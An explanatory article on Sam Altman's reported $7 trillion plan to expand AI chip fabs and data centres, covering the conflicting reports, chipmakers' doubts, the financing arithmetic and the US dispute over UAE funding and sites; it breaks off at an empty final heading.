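# Sam Altman's reported $7 trillion AI chip plan and its critics

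## What Altman was reported to be proposing, and why

In late 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began pitching governments, investors and chipmakers on a plan to expand the world's supply of AI chips. On 8 February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project could cost between $5 trillion and $7 trillion, more than the combined market value of Microsoft and Apple. The figure drew a good deal of mockery, as well as serious objections from chipmakers, officials in Washington and people who worry about the safety of advanced AI. Most of what the public knows about the proposal comes from anonymous sources whose accounts do not fully agree.

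Altman wanted more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most large models train and run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that come mainly from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia designs its GPUs but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC. A chip factory is called a fab, short for fabrication plant, and an advanced one cost $20 billion to $30 billion in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*.

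### Who would build, run and pay for the fabs

The Journal described something closer to a consortium than a company. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, investors would fund a network of new fabs, existing foundries would operate them, and other companies would run the power plants. OpenAI would commit to being a large customer, but the fabs would also sell to others. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeking $7 trillion to solve the global chip shortage* reports that the Journal's sources thought debt could cover much of the cost. Altman had discussed the idea with TSMC, with Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and with Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed of the United Arab Emirates. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking 'trillions' to boost chip manufacturing for AI* cites the Journal as reporting that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, supported it.

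A fab costs tens of billions of dollars before it sells anything, and the foundry that builds it bears the loss if the orders don't arrive. Altman's proposal would address this by having someone else pay for the building and a big buyer promise to take the output. The fullest account of the mechanism is a New York Times report of September 2024, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). In that account, the Emirates would fund several fabs, which would lower TSMC's manufacturing costs. Nvidia could then produce more GPUs, which OpenAI and other companies would put into new data centres.

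The Times report put OpenAI's yearly sales at more than $3 billion and its spending at about $7 billion, so lenders would have needed a lot of confidence that it could earn or raise enough to honour a purchase commitment on this scale. Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024) put the interest on $7 trillion at $280 billion a year, even at the 4% the US Treasury was then paying. That is ten times TSMC's net income for 2023. The calculation assumes that someone borrows the whole amount at once, which no account of the plan suggests, but it gives an idea of how much the new fabs and data centres would have had to earn.

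A Bloomberg article of 16 February, carried by the South African site TechCentral, reported that Altman was still deciding whether to pursue a modest effort in lower-level chips and software or a huge expansion of manufacturing. The choice would determine how much he had to raise. He was considering issuing shares in a new company separate from OpenAI. He had also begun to consider adding green energy to the project, which would raise the cost further. He had told some of the people he met that he could not go ahead without Washington's approval.

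### Where the $7 trillion came from

Reporters had followed the project for some time before any of them reported a figure in the trillions. An early version, codenamed Tigris, may have been a company that mostly designed chips, according to Data Center Dynamics. On 20 January 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) reported that Altman now wanted a worldwide network of fabs and was trying to raise "billions". He had discussed $8 billion to $10 billion with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Less than three weeks later, the Journal reported a figure at least 500 times as large as the amount discussed with G42.

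Only one of the Journal's several sources on the project gave the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reportedly Pitches $7 Trillion AI Funding Project* noted. Fox Business and Data Center Dynamics, however, both attributed the range to the Journal's "sources" in the plural.

Within days, the technology news site The Information disputed that account in an article headlined "No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips". Altman had privately told people that the $7 trillion was the total that all participants would have to invest over a period of years in chip manufacturing and in land and power for data centres. The site did not think the total was necessarily crazy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that week that the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years.

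The third account comes from the Times report. Altman visited TSMC's headquarters soon after he began fundraising and told its executives that his vision of 36 fabs and additional data centres would take $7 trillion and many years, according to two people briefed on the conversation.

These three versions fit together quite well. If Altman was telling people that the whole build-out would take $7 trillion, a listener could easily retell this as an attempt to raise $7 trillion, which would be wrong about who was to pay and when. The breakdown is consistent with this too. The Times gives $43 billion as the top price of a fab, and 36 fabs at that price come to about $1.5 trillion. That leaves more than $5 trillion for data centres, the chips to fill them, and presumably the land and power that The Information mentions. The headlines were about chip factories, but the factories account for less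 than a quarter of the money in the only breakdown these reports contain.

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the Times, "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She added that AI infrastructure could cost everyone combined trillions of dollars over several decades, and that OpenAI was exploring something on the scale of hundreds of billions. Her denial is consistent with the reporting if "considering" means "considering paying for", since nobody claimed that OpenAI would supply the $7 trillion itself. On any broader reading, it contradicts both the account of the TSMC meeting and the nine people close to the discussions who described a multitrillion-dollar effort to the Times. Those people may have been mistaken, but it seems more likely that Bourgeois was choosing her words narrowly, because Altman's own remarks are narrow in the same way.

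The day before the Journal's story, Altman posted on X that the world needed more "fab capacity, energy, datacenters" than people were planning to build (reproduced in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*). He responded to critics by saying that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). The National (2024) reported that the Emirati minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, joked on stage in Dubai on 13 February that he was looking to raise $7 trillion himself, and that Altman laughed and asked to hear how.

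At an Intel event on 21 February, Altman said the "kernel of truth" in the reports was that the world would need far more chips for AI, but "we are not in a place where we have numbers yet" (Liedtke, 2024, *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*). Fierce Electronics reported that he also said one can always find an anonymous source to say something. When Lex Fridman asked him about the figure a month later, Altman replied that he never said "We're raising $7 trillion" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He said his own post on X suggesting $8 trillion was a joke about misinformation.

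The denial covers only "raising" the money, which agrees with The Information's version, and leaves open whether the figure ever came up. The remark about having no numbers yet is hard to reconcile with the TSMC story if the visit to Taiwan came first, as the dating in the Times report suggests. Altman later spoke openly about such sums. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he announced that OpenAI would develop 30 gigawatts of compute worth $1.4 trillion. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

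Some critics doubted that the number described anything real. Mollman (2024) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are 'playing a game of one-upmanship'* that Sam Lessin, an investor and early Facebook executive, called it showmanship in the style of Elon Musk and accused Altman of trying to outdo Musk. Axios advised readers to treat the trillions as "a flag planted in the discourse" and not as a budget. The TSMC meeting counts against the idea that the figure was only publicity, because Altman gave it in private to the company that would have had to build and run the fabs. TSMC could check the number, so it would have been a poor audience for showmanship.

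### The case for building so much

GPUs were scarce in early 2024. Nvidia was rationing its H100, then the leading AI chip, and expected the shortage to last about 18 months, according to Data Center Dynamics. Quartz put the price of one H100 at $40,000. Altman had said repeatedly that OpenAI could not get enough GPUs. Liedtke reported that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said after talks with him and other AI executives that "the volume of chips they say they need is mind-boggling".

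The shortage alone does not justify the plan, though, because fabs take years to build. Those begun in 2024 would have missed most of an 18-month shortage. Ludlow and colleagues reported that Altman was concerned about supply near the end of the decade, and some forecasts put AI chip production below projected demand. The plan would be worth trillions only if demand kept growing long after the first rush.

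Altman expected this because he thought demand for compute would behave like demand for energy, a comparison he made on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He contrasted compute with phone chips. Perhaps six billion people own a phone and replace it every two years, so the market needs about three billion chips a year. A manufacturer that made 30 billion would not sell ten times as many phones, because most people want only one. Compute, he argued, has no such ceiling, and it makes sense to talk about demand for it only at a given price. People will save expensive compute for something like the search for a cancer cure, but if it is cheap they will also have an AI reading their email all day. Three people told the Times that he made the same point about electricity in private, saying that people found better ways of using it as supply spread and that he expected data centres to go the same way.

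The comparison with electricity is a good argument that people will use more compute as it gets cheaper, which hardly anyone would deny, but it is weaker on how much more. Investors also need to know whether users will pay enough at the lower price to cover the cost of the fabs and data centres, and they can't learn that from the history of electricity.

In 2024 Scott Alexander, an industry outsider who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made what he called a very rough estimate of the demand from AI training. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million. He guessed $2.5 billion for GPT-5, but labelled that figure extremely unreliable. On these figures, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. Using a factor of 30, he got $75 billion for GPT-6 and about $2 trillion for GPT-7.

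He applied the same 30-fold increase per generation to computing capacity. Training GPT-4 had used roughly one two-thousandth of the world's computing capacity for six months. GPT-5 would therefore need a seventieth of it, GPT-6 half, and GPT-7 fifteen times all the computers in existence. But the world's stock of computers grows about tenfold every five years, so assuming five years between models, he lowered GPT-6's share to a tenth and GPT-7's to a third. Even a third is far more than one company could expect to buy while competing with its rivals, so chip production would have to grow enormously. Electricity would be a similar problem. GPT-6 would draw 10 gigawatts for six months, half the output of the world's largest power plant, the Three Gorges Dam in China.

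On this arithmetic, $7 trillion looks like the price of getting two or three generations ahead and building the fabs and power plants before anyone needs them. Alexander compared the process to an epidemic. Spending keeps accelerating if each model is impressive enough to attract the money for the next, or useful enough to make the next one cheaper. Otherwise the boom ends and the bigger models arrive decades later, as ordinary investment slowly adds capacity. He thought Altman would probably not get his money, and he preferred the slower route for safety reasons.

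There is still no firm test of the factor of 30, because OpenAI does not publish the cost of individual training runs. The names of later models don't help, because Alexander was counting leaps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whatever OpenAI called the result. The closest available check is OpenAI's own planning. By September 2024, according to the Times, it was proposing data centres at $100 billion and 5 gigawatts each, roughly in line with Alexander's estimate for GPT-6. But a data centre runs for years and is used for many models, so a single training run would account for only part of its cost.

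How large the plan looks depends as much on its duration as on the total. The Algorithmic Bridge, trying to reason as Altman might, assumed the project would take 10 or 20 years, perhaps more. Spread over 20 years, $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, which is a third of one per cent of the world's output in 2023 but two-thirds of the chip industry's $527 billion in sales that year. By the figures in Tom's Hardware, the 36 fabs alone would cost under $80 billion a year, which looks much less outlandish given that chipmakers spent $99.5 billion on fab equipment in 2022. Over five years, each of these annual costs would be four times as high. Altman's "many years", at TSMC, and Bourgeois's "several decades" are too vague to serve as a timetable.

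### The retreat to hundreds of billions

By September 2024 Altman had cut the target to hundreds of billions of dollars, the nine people told the Times. TSMC's executives had found the original idea absurd, and American officials had balked at the Emirates' part in it. He now sought to win over Washington by helping to build data centres in the United States first. At a White House meeting that month he presented an OpenAI study, "Infrastructure Is Destiny", which called for the $100 billion data centres. Each would hold two million AI chips and cost about 20 times as much as the most powerful data centres of the day. He told the officials that the programme could create up to 500,000 jobs.

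OpenAI was still pursuing projects in other countries. Its executives had talked to Japanese officials about getting 5 gigawatts of power from nuclear plants that had stood idle since the Fukushima disaster, and one official laughed at the amount. In Germany, they explored building a data centre in the North Sea that would run on 7 gigawatts of offshore wind. Even people close to the talks were unsure who would pay for all this and who would receive the money.

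Fabs had become a less prominent part of the proposal. The study that Altman took to the White House called for data centers, each of which would still need a supply of two million chips. TSMC told the Times that it was open to discussions but was focused on its existing expansion and had "no new investment plans to disclose at this time."

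## Why chipmakers objected, and what has been spent since

Chipmakers and analysts doubted Altman's plan for several reasons. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the world would not need to spend so much. TSMC doubted there would be enough orders to fill 36 new fabs, and others doubted there were enough people to run them. Some commentators calculated the interest and concluded that nobody could pay it. These doubts are best tested one at a time, with data centres treated separately from fabs, because the boom since 2024 has put far more money into data centres than into fabs.

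### Whether faster chips would lower the bill

Huang responded to the $7 trillion figure on 12 February 2024, at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He argued that computers get faster, so buyers would need fewer of them. If you assume that they never get faster, he said, you might conclude that AI needs "14 different planets and three different galaxies and four more Suns" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI*). He claimed that Nvidia had advanced computing and AI by a factor of a million in ten years, and said people should expect the same again.

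A million-fold gain in ten years means a factor of four every year. Single chips have improved much more slowly. Tom's Hardware lists 125 trillion operations per second for the V100 in 2018 and 1,979 trillion for the H200, Nvidia's newest chip at the time of the speech. That is a 16-fold gain in about six years, compared with about 4,000-fold at Huang's rate. The rest presumably came from better software, simpler arithmetic and linking more chips together, which doesn't save money because customers have to buy the extra chips.

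Even if the price of computation does fall, spending on it may not. Suppose a company buys 100 units of compute at $1 million each, for $100 million, and the price then falls to $100,000. If the company now buys 500 units, it spends $50 million and Huang is right. If it buys 3,000, it spends $300 million. Spending falls only if demand grows by a smaller factor than the price drops, which here means less than tenfold.

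Huang also expected more spending, but he disagreed with Altman about how much. According to Data Center Dynamics, he told the same audience that the world had about $1 trillion worth of data centres and would have $2 trillion worth within four or five years. He also had a commercial interest in the question. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Tech Advances Will Keep AI Cost in Check* (2024) described Altman's venture as a would-be rival to Nvidia, and extra capacity would have eased the shortage that kept Nvidia's GPU prices high. In the Times's version of the plan, though, the new fabs would have made more of Nvidia's own chips, so Huang also stood to gain.

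Huang's 2024 forecast turned out to be much too low. An extra $1 trillion over four to five years is $200 billion to $250 billion a year worldwide. Nvidia alone took in $107.6 billion from its data-centre business in the three months to 25 October 2026, so it now sells that much every six or seven months. Its total revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and it expects about $130 billion in the next one, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In March 2026, Huang forecast $1 trillion in orders for Nvidia's most advanced AI chips through 2027, according to Goldman's *Nvidia just forecast $1 trillion in AI demand* (2026). His 2024 figure was for the value of all installed data centres, which grows more slowly than spending because owners scrap old equipment, but that probably explains only a small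 part of the gap.

As Altman had predicted, Nvidia's customers spent more on its chips in these years even as the chips got faster. The data-centre part of his $7 trillion, roughly $5.5 trillion after subtracting about $1.5 trillion for the fabs, also no longer looks so outsized. At the October 2026 rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales would total $5.5 trillion in under 13 years. This supports Altman's number only if he meant it to cover a decade or more and if customers keep buying at this rate.

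### Why TSMC did not want 36 fabs

After Altman's visit, TSMC's executives began calling him a "podcasting bro", according to one of the people who described the meeting to the Times (Oman Observer). A Bloomberg columnist asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, about the plan on the day in 2024 that he also became chairman. Wei replied that Altman was "too aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe" (Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024)).

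TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had already hinted at such requests. On 24 February 2024, at the opening of a TSMC plant in Japan, he said unnamed customers were now asking for three, five or ten whole fabs instead of tens of thousands of wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs make chips. "I can hardly believe that one," he said, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by T0@st, a news editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp. Chang expected the real demand for AI chips to fall somewhere in the very wide range between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs.

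TSMC's more specific reason for refusing was that it feared it could not keep the new fabs at or above the 80% utilisation it required, and its projections did not show enough demand for more than 30 of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. Utilisation matters because most of a fab's cost is the same however many chips it makes. A $43 billion fab costs $4.3 billion a year when spread over ten years. Each wafer carries a quarter more of that cost at 80% utilisation than in a full fab, and twice as much at 50%. For 36 fabs the cost would be about $155 billion a year, compared with TSMC's total 2023 profit of about $28 billion.

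Under Altman's plan, outside investors, not TSMC, would have paid for the fabs. But TSMC still had a reason to refuse, because chipmakers cut prices to fill half-empty fabs, and the new fabs would have competed with the ones it already had. OpenAI's promise to buy chips was supposed to keep the new fabs busy, but OpenAI's yearly sales would not have covered a tenth of the cost of one fab.

Axios thought the practical obstacles were even bigger than the financial ones, because there was already an extreme shortage of people qualified to build chip factories. Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said that few people in the world could manage one advanced fab, "let alone the 300" that $7 trillion would buy (Nover, in *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star*). The 300 comes from assuming that all the money would go into fabs. Altman's 36 would have been much easier to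 staff, but TSMC had run into delays and labour disputes with even one fab, its first in America, in Arizona.

Nobody has since tried to build 36 fabs, so there is no direct test of whether it was possible. TSMC has expanded at its own pace, from capital spending of $32 billion in 2023 to a planned record of up to $56 billion for 2026, according to Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. That is a rise of up to 75% in three years, while Nvidia's revenue doubled in the last year. Even at the 2026 rate, TSMC would need nearly 28 years to spend $1.5 trillion, and its budget also has to cover everything else it builds.

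There is a good case that the industry built too little. In June 2026 Wei told shareholders that TSMC was still adding capacity to meet unprecedented demand. By then a shortage of memory chips was hurting sales of personal computers, and Wei said that some memory makers had suddenly raised prices by 400%. According to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026), the memory company Micron has sold more than three-quarters of what it expects to ship in its 2027 financial year and cannot tell when supply will catch up. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, also says that demand exceeds supply. Several extra fabs started in 2024 would probably have had customers, but it doesn't follow that 36 would have, since many of them would not be open yet and their owners would need orders well into the 2030s.

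By then Elon Musk also had a plan on this scale, for a plant called Terafab that would produce a million wafers a month. When a shareholder asked about it at the June meeting, Wei replied, "I would say only 'good luck'", and added that it would take a long time. TSMC's complaint in 2024 had been that there would not be enough orders, but Wei was now stressing how hard it is to build cutting-edge plants from scratch. One would expect him to say that about a competitor.

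Altman himself has since raised the worry about orders. At an event held by the news site Semafor on 16 November 2026, he said that many companies now make AI chips and that many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and a few others. They were all talking to the same suppliers, he said, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". Constantin (2026), in *‘Heroes have flaws’*, reports that Altman was explaining earlier remarks to Samsung executives about double counting.

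Suppose AI companies will need 100,000 chips next year, and three chip designers each expect to supply 60,000 of them. The foundries will receive requests for 180,000 chips, 80,000 more than the AI companies need. A foundry that trusted every request would build far too much. TSMC had feared a similar outcome from Altman's proposal.

Altman called the building of data centres solid and expected demand for compute to keep growing in the long run, but he was unsure whether supply and demand would match over shorter periods. Such mismatches are a particular problem for fab owners, because two slow years are enough to push a new fab below 80% utilisation. Altman is also a customer of these suppliers, and he may benefit if they think they are competing for his orders.

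### Who could pay

The financial objection started from the size of the sum. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nover that $7 trillion was larger than the entire semiconductor industry. It was about 13 times the $527 billion of chips sold in 2023. Axios calculated that it was 219 times TSMC's capital spending that year and 206 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Most of these comparisons set spending over many years against a single year's sales or budget. They show how large the number was, but they don't show that investors could never raise it.

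Axios's estimate of $280 billion a year in interest is a more serious argument, but it has the same weakness. If investors had borrowed the $7 trillion in equal parts over ten years, the interest at 4% would have been $28 billion in the first year and reached $280 billion only in the tenth. In other ways the estimate was too low. A chip venture would have paid a higher rate than the US Treasury's 4%, and its investors would also have had to earn their money back before the equipment went out of date. If $5.5 trillion of data centres lasted ten years on average, that would take another $550 billion a year.

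In February 2024 Axios also wrote that the $280 billion in yearly interest on $7 trillion was 30 times Nvidia's net income. That implies a profit of about $9.3 billion, which looks like the figure for a single quarter. Nvidia made seven times as much, $65.3 billion, in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate it earns about $261 billion a year, almost enough to pay the interest. If Nvidia meets its sales forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter, its sales will be running at $520 billion a year, nearly as much as the entire chip industry sold in 2023, though some of Nvidia's sales are of complete computer systems.

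These figures show that buyers found far more money than the sceptics of 2024 thought possible. Nvidia's profit is part of what its customers pay for their data centres, so it isn't evidence that they can afford the spending. OpenAI is one of the largest of these customers, and its finances look very different from Nvidia's.

By late 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion, while its revenue was reportedly $13 billion a year. When the podcast host Brad Gerstner asked how OpenAI could afford this, Altman said that revenue was "well more" than reported and growing steeply, and that OpenAI was making "a forward bet" that the growth would continue (Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). He admitted that OpenAI could stumble. Microsoft's accounts implied that OpenAI had lost about $12 billion in the previous quarter.

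The commitments are mostly contracts to rent data centres and buy the chips inside them, and none of the main ones is for a fab. The largest is part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of US data centres. The investor and blogger Tunguz describes a $500 billion build-out with the software company Oracle, to which OpenAI has agreed to pay $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. OpenAI also agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and to pay Amazon $38 billion over seven years. By August 2026, according to Duprey, it had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems through 2030, though it has yet to install most of them. Two years earlier, a Japanese official had laughed when OpenAI asked for 5 gigawatts. The industry would now take that number seriously, although the official may still have been right about Japan.

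OpenAI's total has changed since then. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, which looked like a retreat from $1.4 trillion. In July, however, a presentation obtained by the Financial Times put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan warns that the February figure may not have included all the infrastructure. The $1.4 trillion was for 30 gigawatts of compute, however long that took, so it is hard to say how much of the apparent cut was real. On any of these figures, OpenAI alone is planning to spend the "hundreds of billions" its spokeswoman mentioned in 2024.

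In the same presentation, OpenAI projects that its revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It still expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those five years. That shortfall is slightly smaller than the one it projected in May, even though its plans for compute have grown, because partners are paying for much of the construction. Some people already doubt the revenue forecasts. OpenAI reportedly missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*).

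Nvidia, one of the partners, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but settled for a $30 billion stake in early 2026 (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). It also proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, then cut that to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026). Duprey reports that Nvidia expects AI companies it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year. Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips therefore depends on its willingness to take risks for its customers, which makes its sales a weaker sign of what AI users will pay for than they first appear.

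Lenders and suppliers also depend on very few buyers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the small newsletter AIStockWire, adds up the signed contracts for AI compute and attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. It counts contracts at face value, even when the amount is only an upper limit, so the companies may pay less. Anthropic cannot normally cancel about $442 billion of its share. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot easily judge how firm its commitments are.

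By November 2026 investors had become more nervous. Shares in AI companies were falling, and Nvidia's dropped 29% in the month to 17 November. Part of that fall may have been a reaction to Huang's resignation, which Nvidia said took place on 12 November, rather than to AI spending. But investors were also asking whether smaller companies that rent out GPUs could finance their contracts at a profit. CoreWeave, one such company, had just lost $709 million in a quarter, and the net debt of another, IREN, had jumped to $4.4 billion.

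Altman was not worried about raising money. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public that week. When the interviewer at the Semafor event asked whether this would leave too little money for OpenAI, he said that over the past year there had been "way too much investor demand and not enough supply". OpenAI will need that demand to last, because its payments to Oracle are due to start in 2027 and, at $60 billion a year, are well above everything it expects to earn in 2026.

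## The dispute over Gulf money and Gulf sites

Washington's objections to Altman's plan were mainly about the United Arab Emirates, which was to pay for some of the fabs and host some of the data centres. Altman reportedly discussed the venture with Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Tahnoun also controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. G42 had been OpenAI's partner in the Middle East since October 2023. OpenAI also discussed funding with MGX, an investment company the UAE set up to invest in AI. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, refers to "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX". Because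 the man behind OpenAI's partner and its possible investor was also the national security adviser, American officials had reason to treat a deal with either company as a deal with the Emirati state.

### Money, location and control

People arguing about the plan in 2024 often treated who would pay for the facilities, where they would be built and who would run them as one question. But an Emirati fund could pay for a fab in Arizona, and an American company could run a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The US government also has different powers over funding, location and operation.

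The US government can control the money through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investment in American businesses. Nover gives the examples of the first Trump administration stopping Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm, and a fund with Chinese capital from buying Lattice Semiconductor. The committee could have reviewed an Emirati stake in OpenAI or in a new American chip company, but it would probably have had no say over Emirati money for a TSMC fab in Taiwan.

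Export controls give Washington its power over where sites are built. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain chips and chipmaking tools to the UAE. The department also has some power over who runs a data centre, because it can approve particular users and attach conditions to licences.

Export licences were the more immediate obstacle for Altman. In early 2024 the committee had no Emirati investment to review, but any data centre in the UAE would have needed licences for its Nvidia chips, and a fab there would have needed them for some of its equipment.

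### The worry about China

Hanna Dohmen, the Georgetown University analyst, objected to Gulf funding. She told Nover that Washington wanted chip factories in the United States but would probably be reluctant to accept the Emirati government's involvement even there, because of Emirati companies' relations with Chinese ones. She said lawmakers worried that G42 was already dealing with blacklisted Chinese firms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the United States would be mad to let the new fabs go to the UAE and wanted them only in reliably friendly countries.

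Some officials in the White House and Congress feared that facilities in the UAE would give China a back door to important technology, according to the New York Times account in the Oman Observer. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told the Times that researchers had found Emirati universities working with Chinese universities that have ties to China's military. This is fairly weak evidence about chips, since joint research is very different from smuggling GPUs, but it does show that people with access to Emirati facilities might also have Chinese military contacts.

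A more serious allegation became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a 2022 US intelligence assessment, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The assessment concluded that G42 had passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei, and that China had then used it to improve two of its missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The assessment is secret, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. But if the report is right, officials considering Altman's plan in 2024 had stronger grounds for caution than they could discuss in public.

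China could benefit from Gulf facilities in several ways. Someone could ship the chips on to China, or Chinese companies could rent them remotely. Spies could also steal an AI model's weights, the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. A chip factory would add the risk of losing manufacturing know-how. American operators can reduce all of these risks, but they would have to monitor their customers as well as guard their buildings.

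### What the Emirates could offer

The UAE had the capital and spare electricity that Altman needed. In the United States, a lack of power was already holding up new data centres. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, told the Times in March 2024 that there "is a business case" for such a giant deal.

At the White House in September 2024, Altman also warned officials that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. A rich country that wants an AI industry will look for another partner if its first choice refuses, but China was poorly placed to replace Nvidia because American export controls were limiting its own supply of advanced chips.

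The UAE later agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times. Altman was partly right, since the United States did win that promise by making a deal. But the promise also suggests that the UAE did not see China as an equal alternative, so Washington could set conditions and take its time.

G42 responded to the security concerns with a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which governs how it uses American chips. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would keep building as much in the United States as it did at home (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). After a meeting in March 2026, the US State Department acknowledged G42's progress on the system (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*,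 2026). This acknowledgment is better evidence than G42's own assurances, although by then the department also had a deal to defend.

### The 2025 agreement and Stargate UAE

The Biden administration was cautious about the UAE but still dealt with it. In September 2024 President Biden and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, met at the White House and told their officials to draft a memorandum on AI cooperation. The Emirati firm MGX was a potential investor in OpenAI at the time, and invested that autumn. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it named MGX as one of four initial shareholders. Emirati money went into OpenAI and its American projects before the US government had agreed to any large OpenAI site in the Gulf.

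That agreement came in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced a 10-square-mile campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it and American companies would help run it. The computing power was for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and both governments promised stricter checks on customers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres.

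OpenAI's part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also involved (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. The press release *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) gives a figure of up to $10 billion, perhaps because it leaves out the chips.

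The agreement reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need about 100,000 chips, so a full year's quota would be enough for roughly 1 gigawatt. Even if every chip went to the campus, filling it would take five years.

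In practice the chips arrived much more slowly. In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth for American customers, such as Oracle, to use in the UAE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The approval came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)). G42 had to wait until November for permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its reported annual share. The department made that permission conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first batch under the agreement arrived in May 2026.

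Up to this point, the arrangement answered some of the 2024 objections. The UAE was paying for much of the construction and the site was in Abu Dhabi, but American companies were to run OpenAI's cluster and Washington could still refuse each licence. But in May 2025 a group of Senate Democrats, including Warren and Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, warned that the Gulf deals could expose advanced technology to China and Russia and leave fewer chips for American companies, The Japan Times reported.

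### Chips without licences

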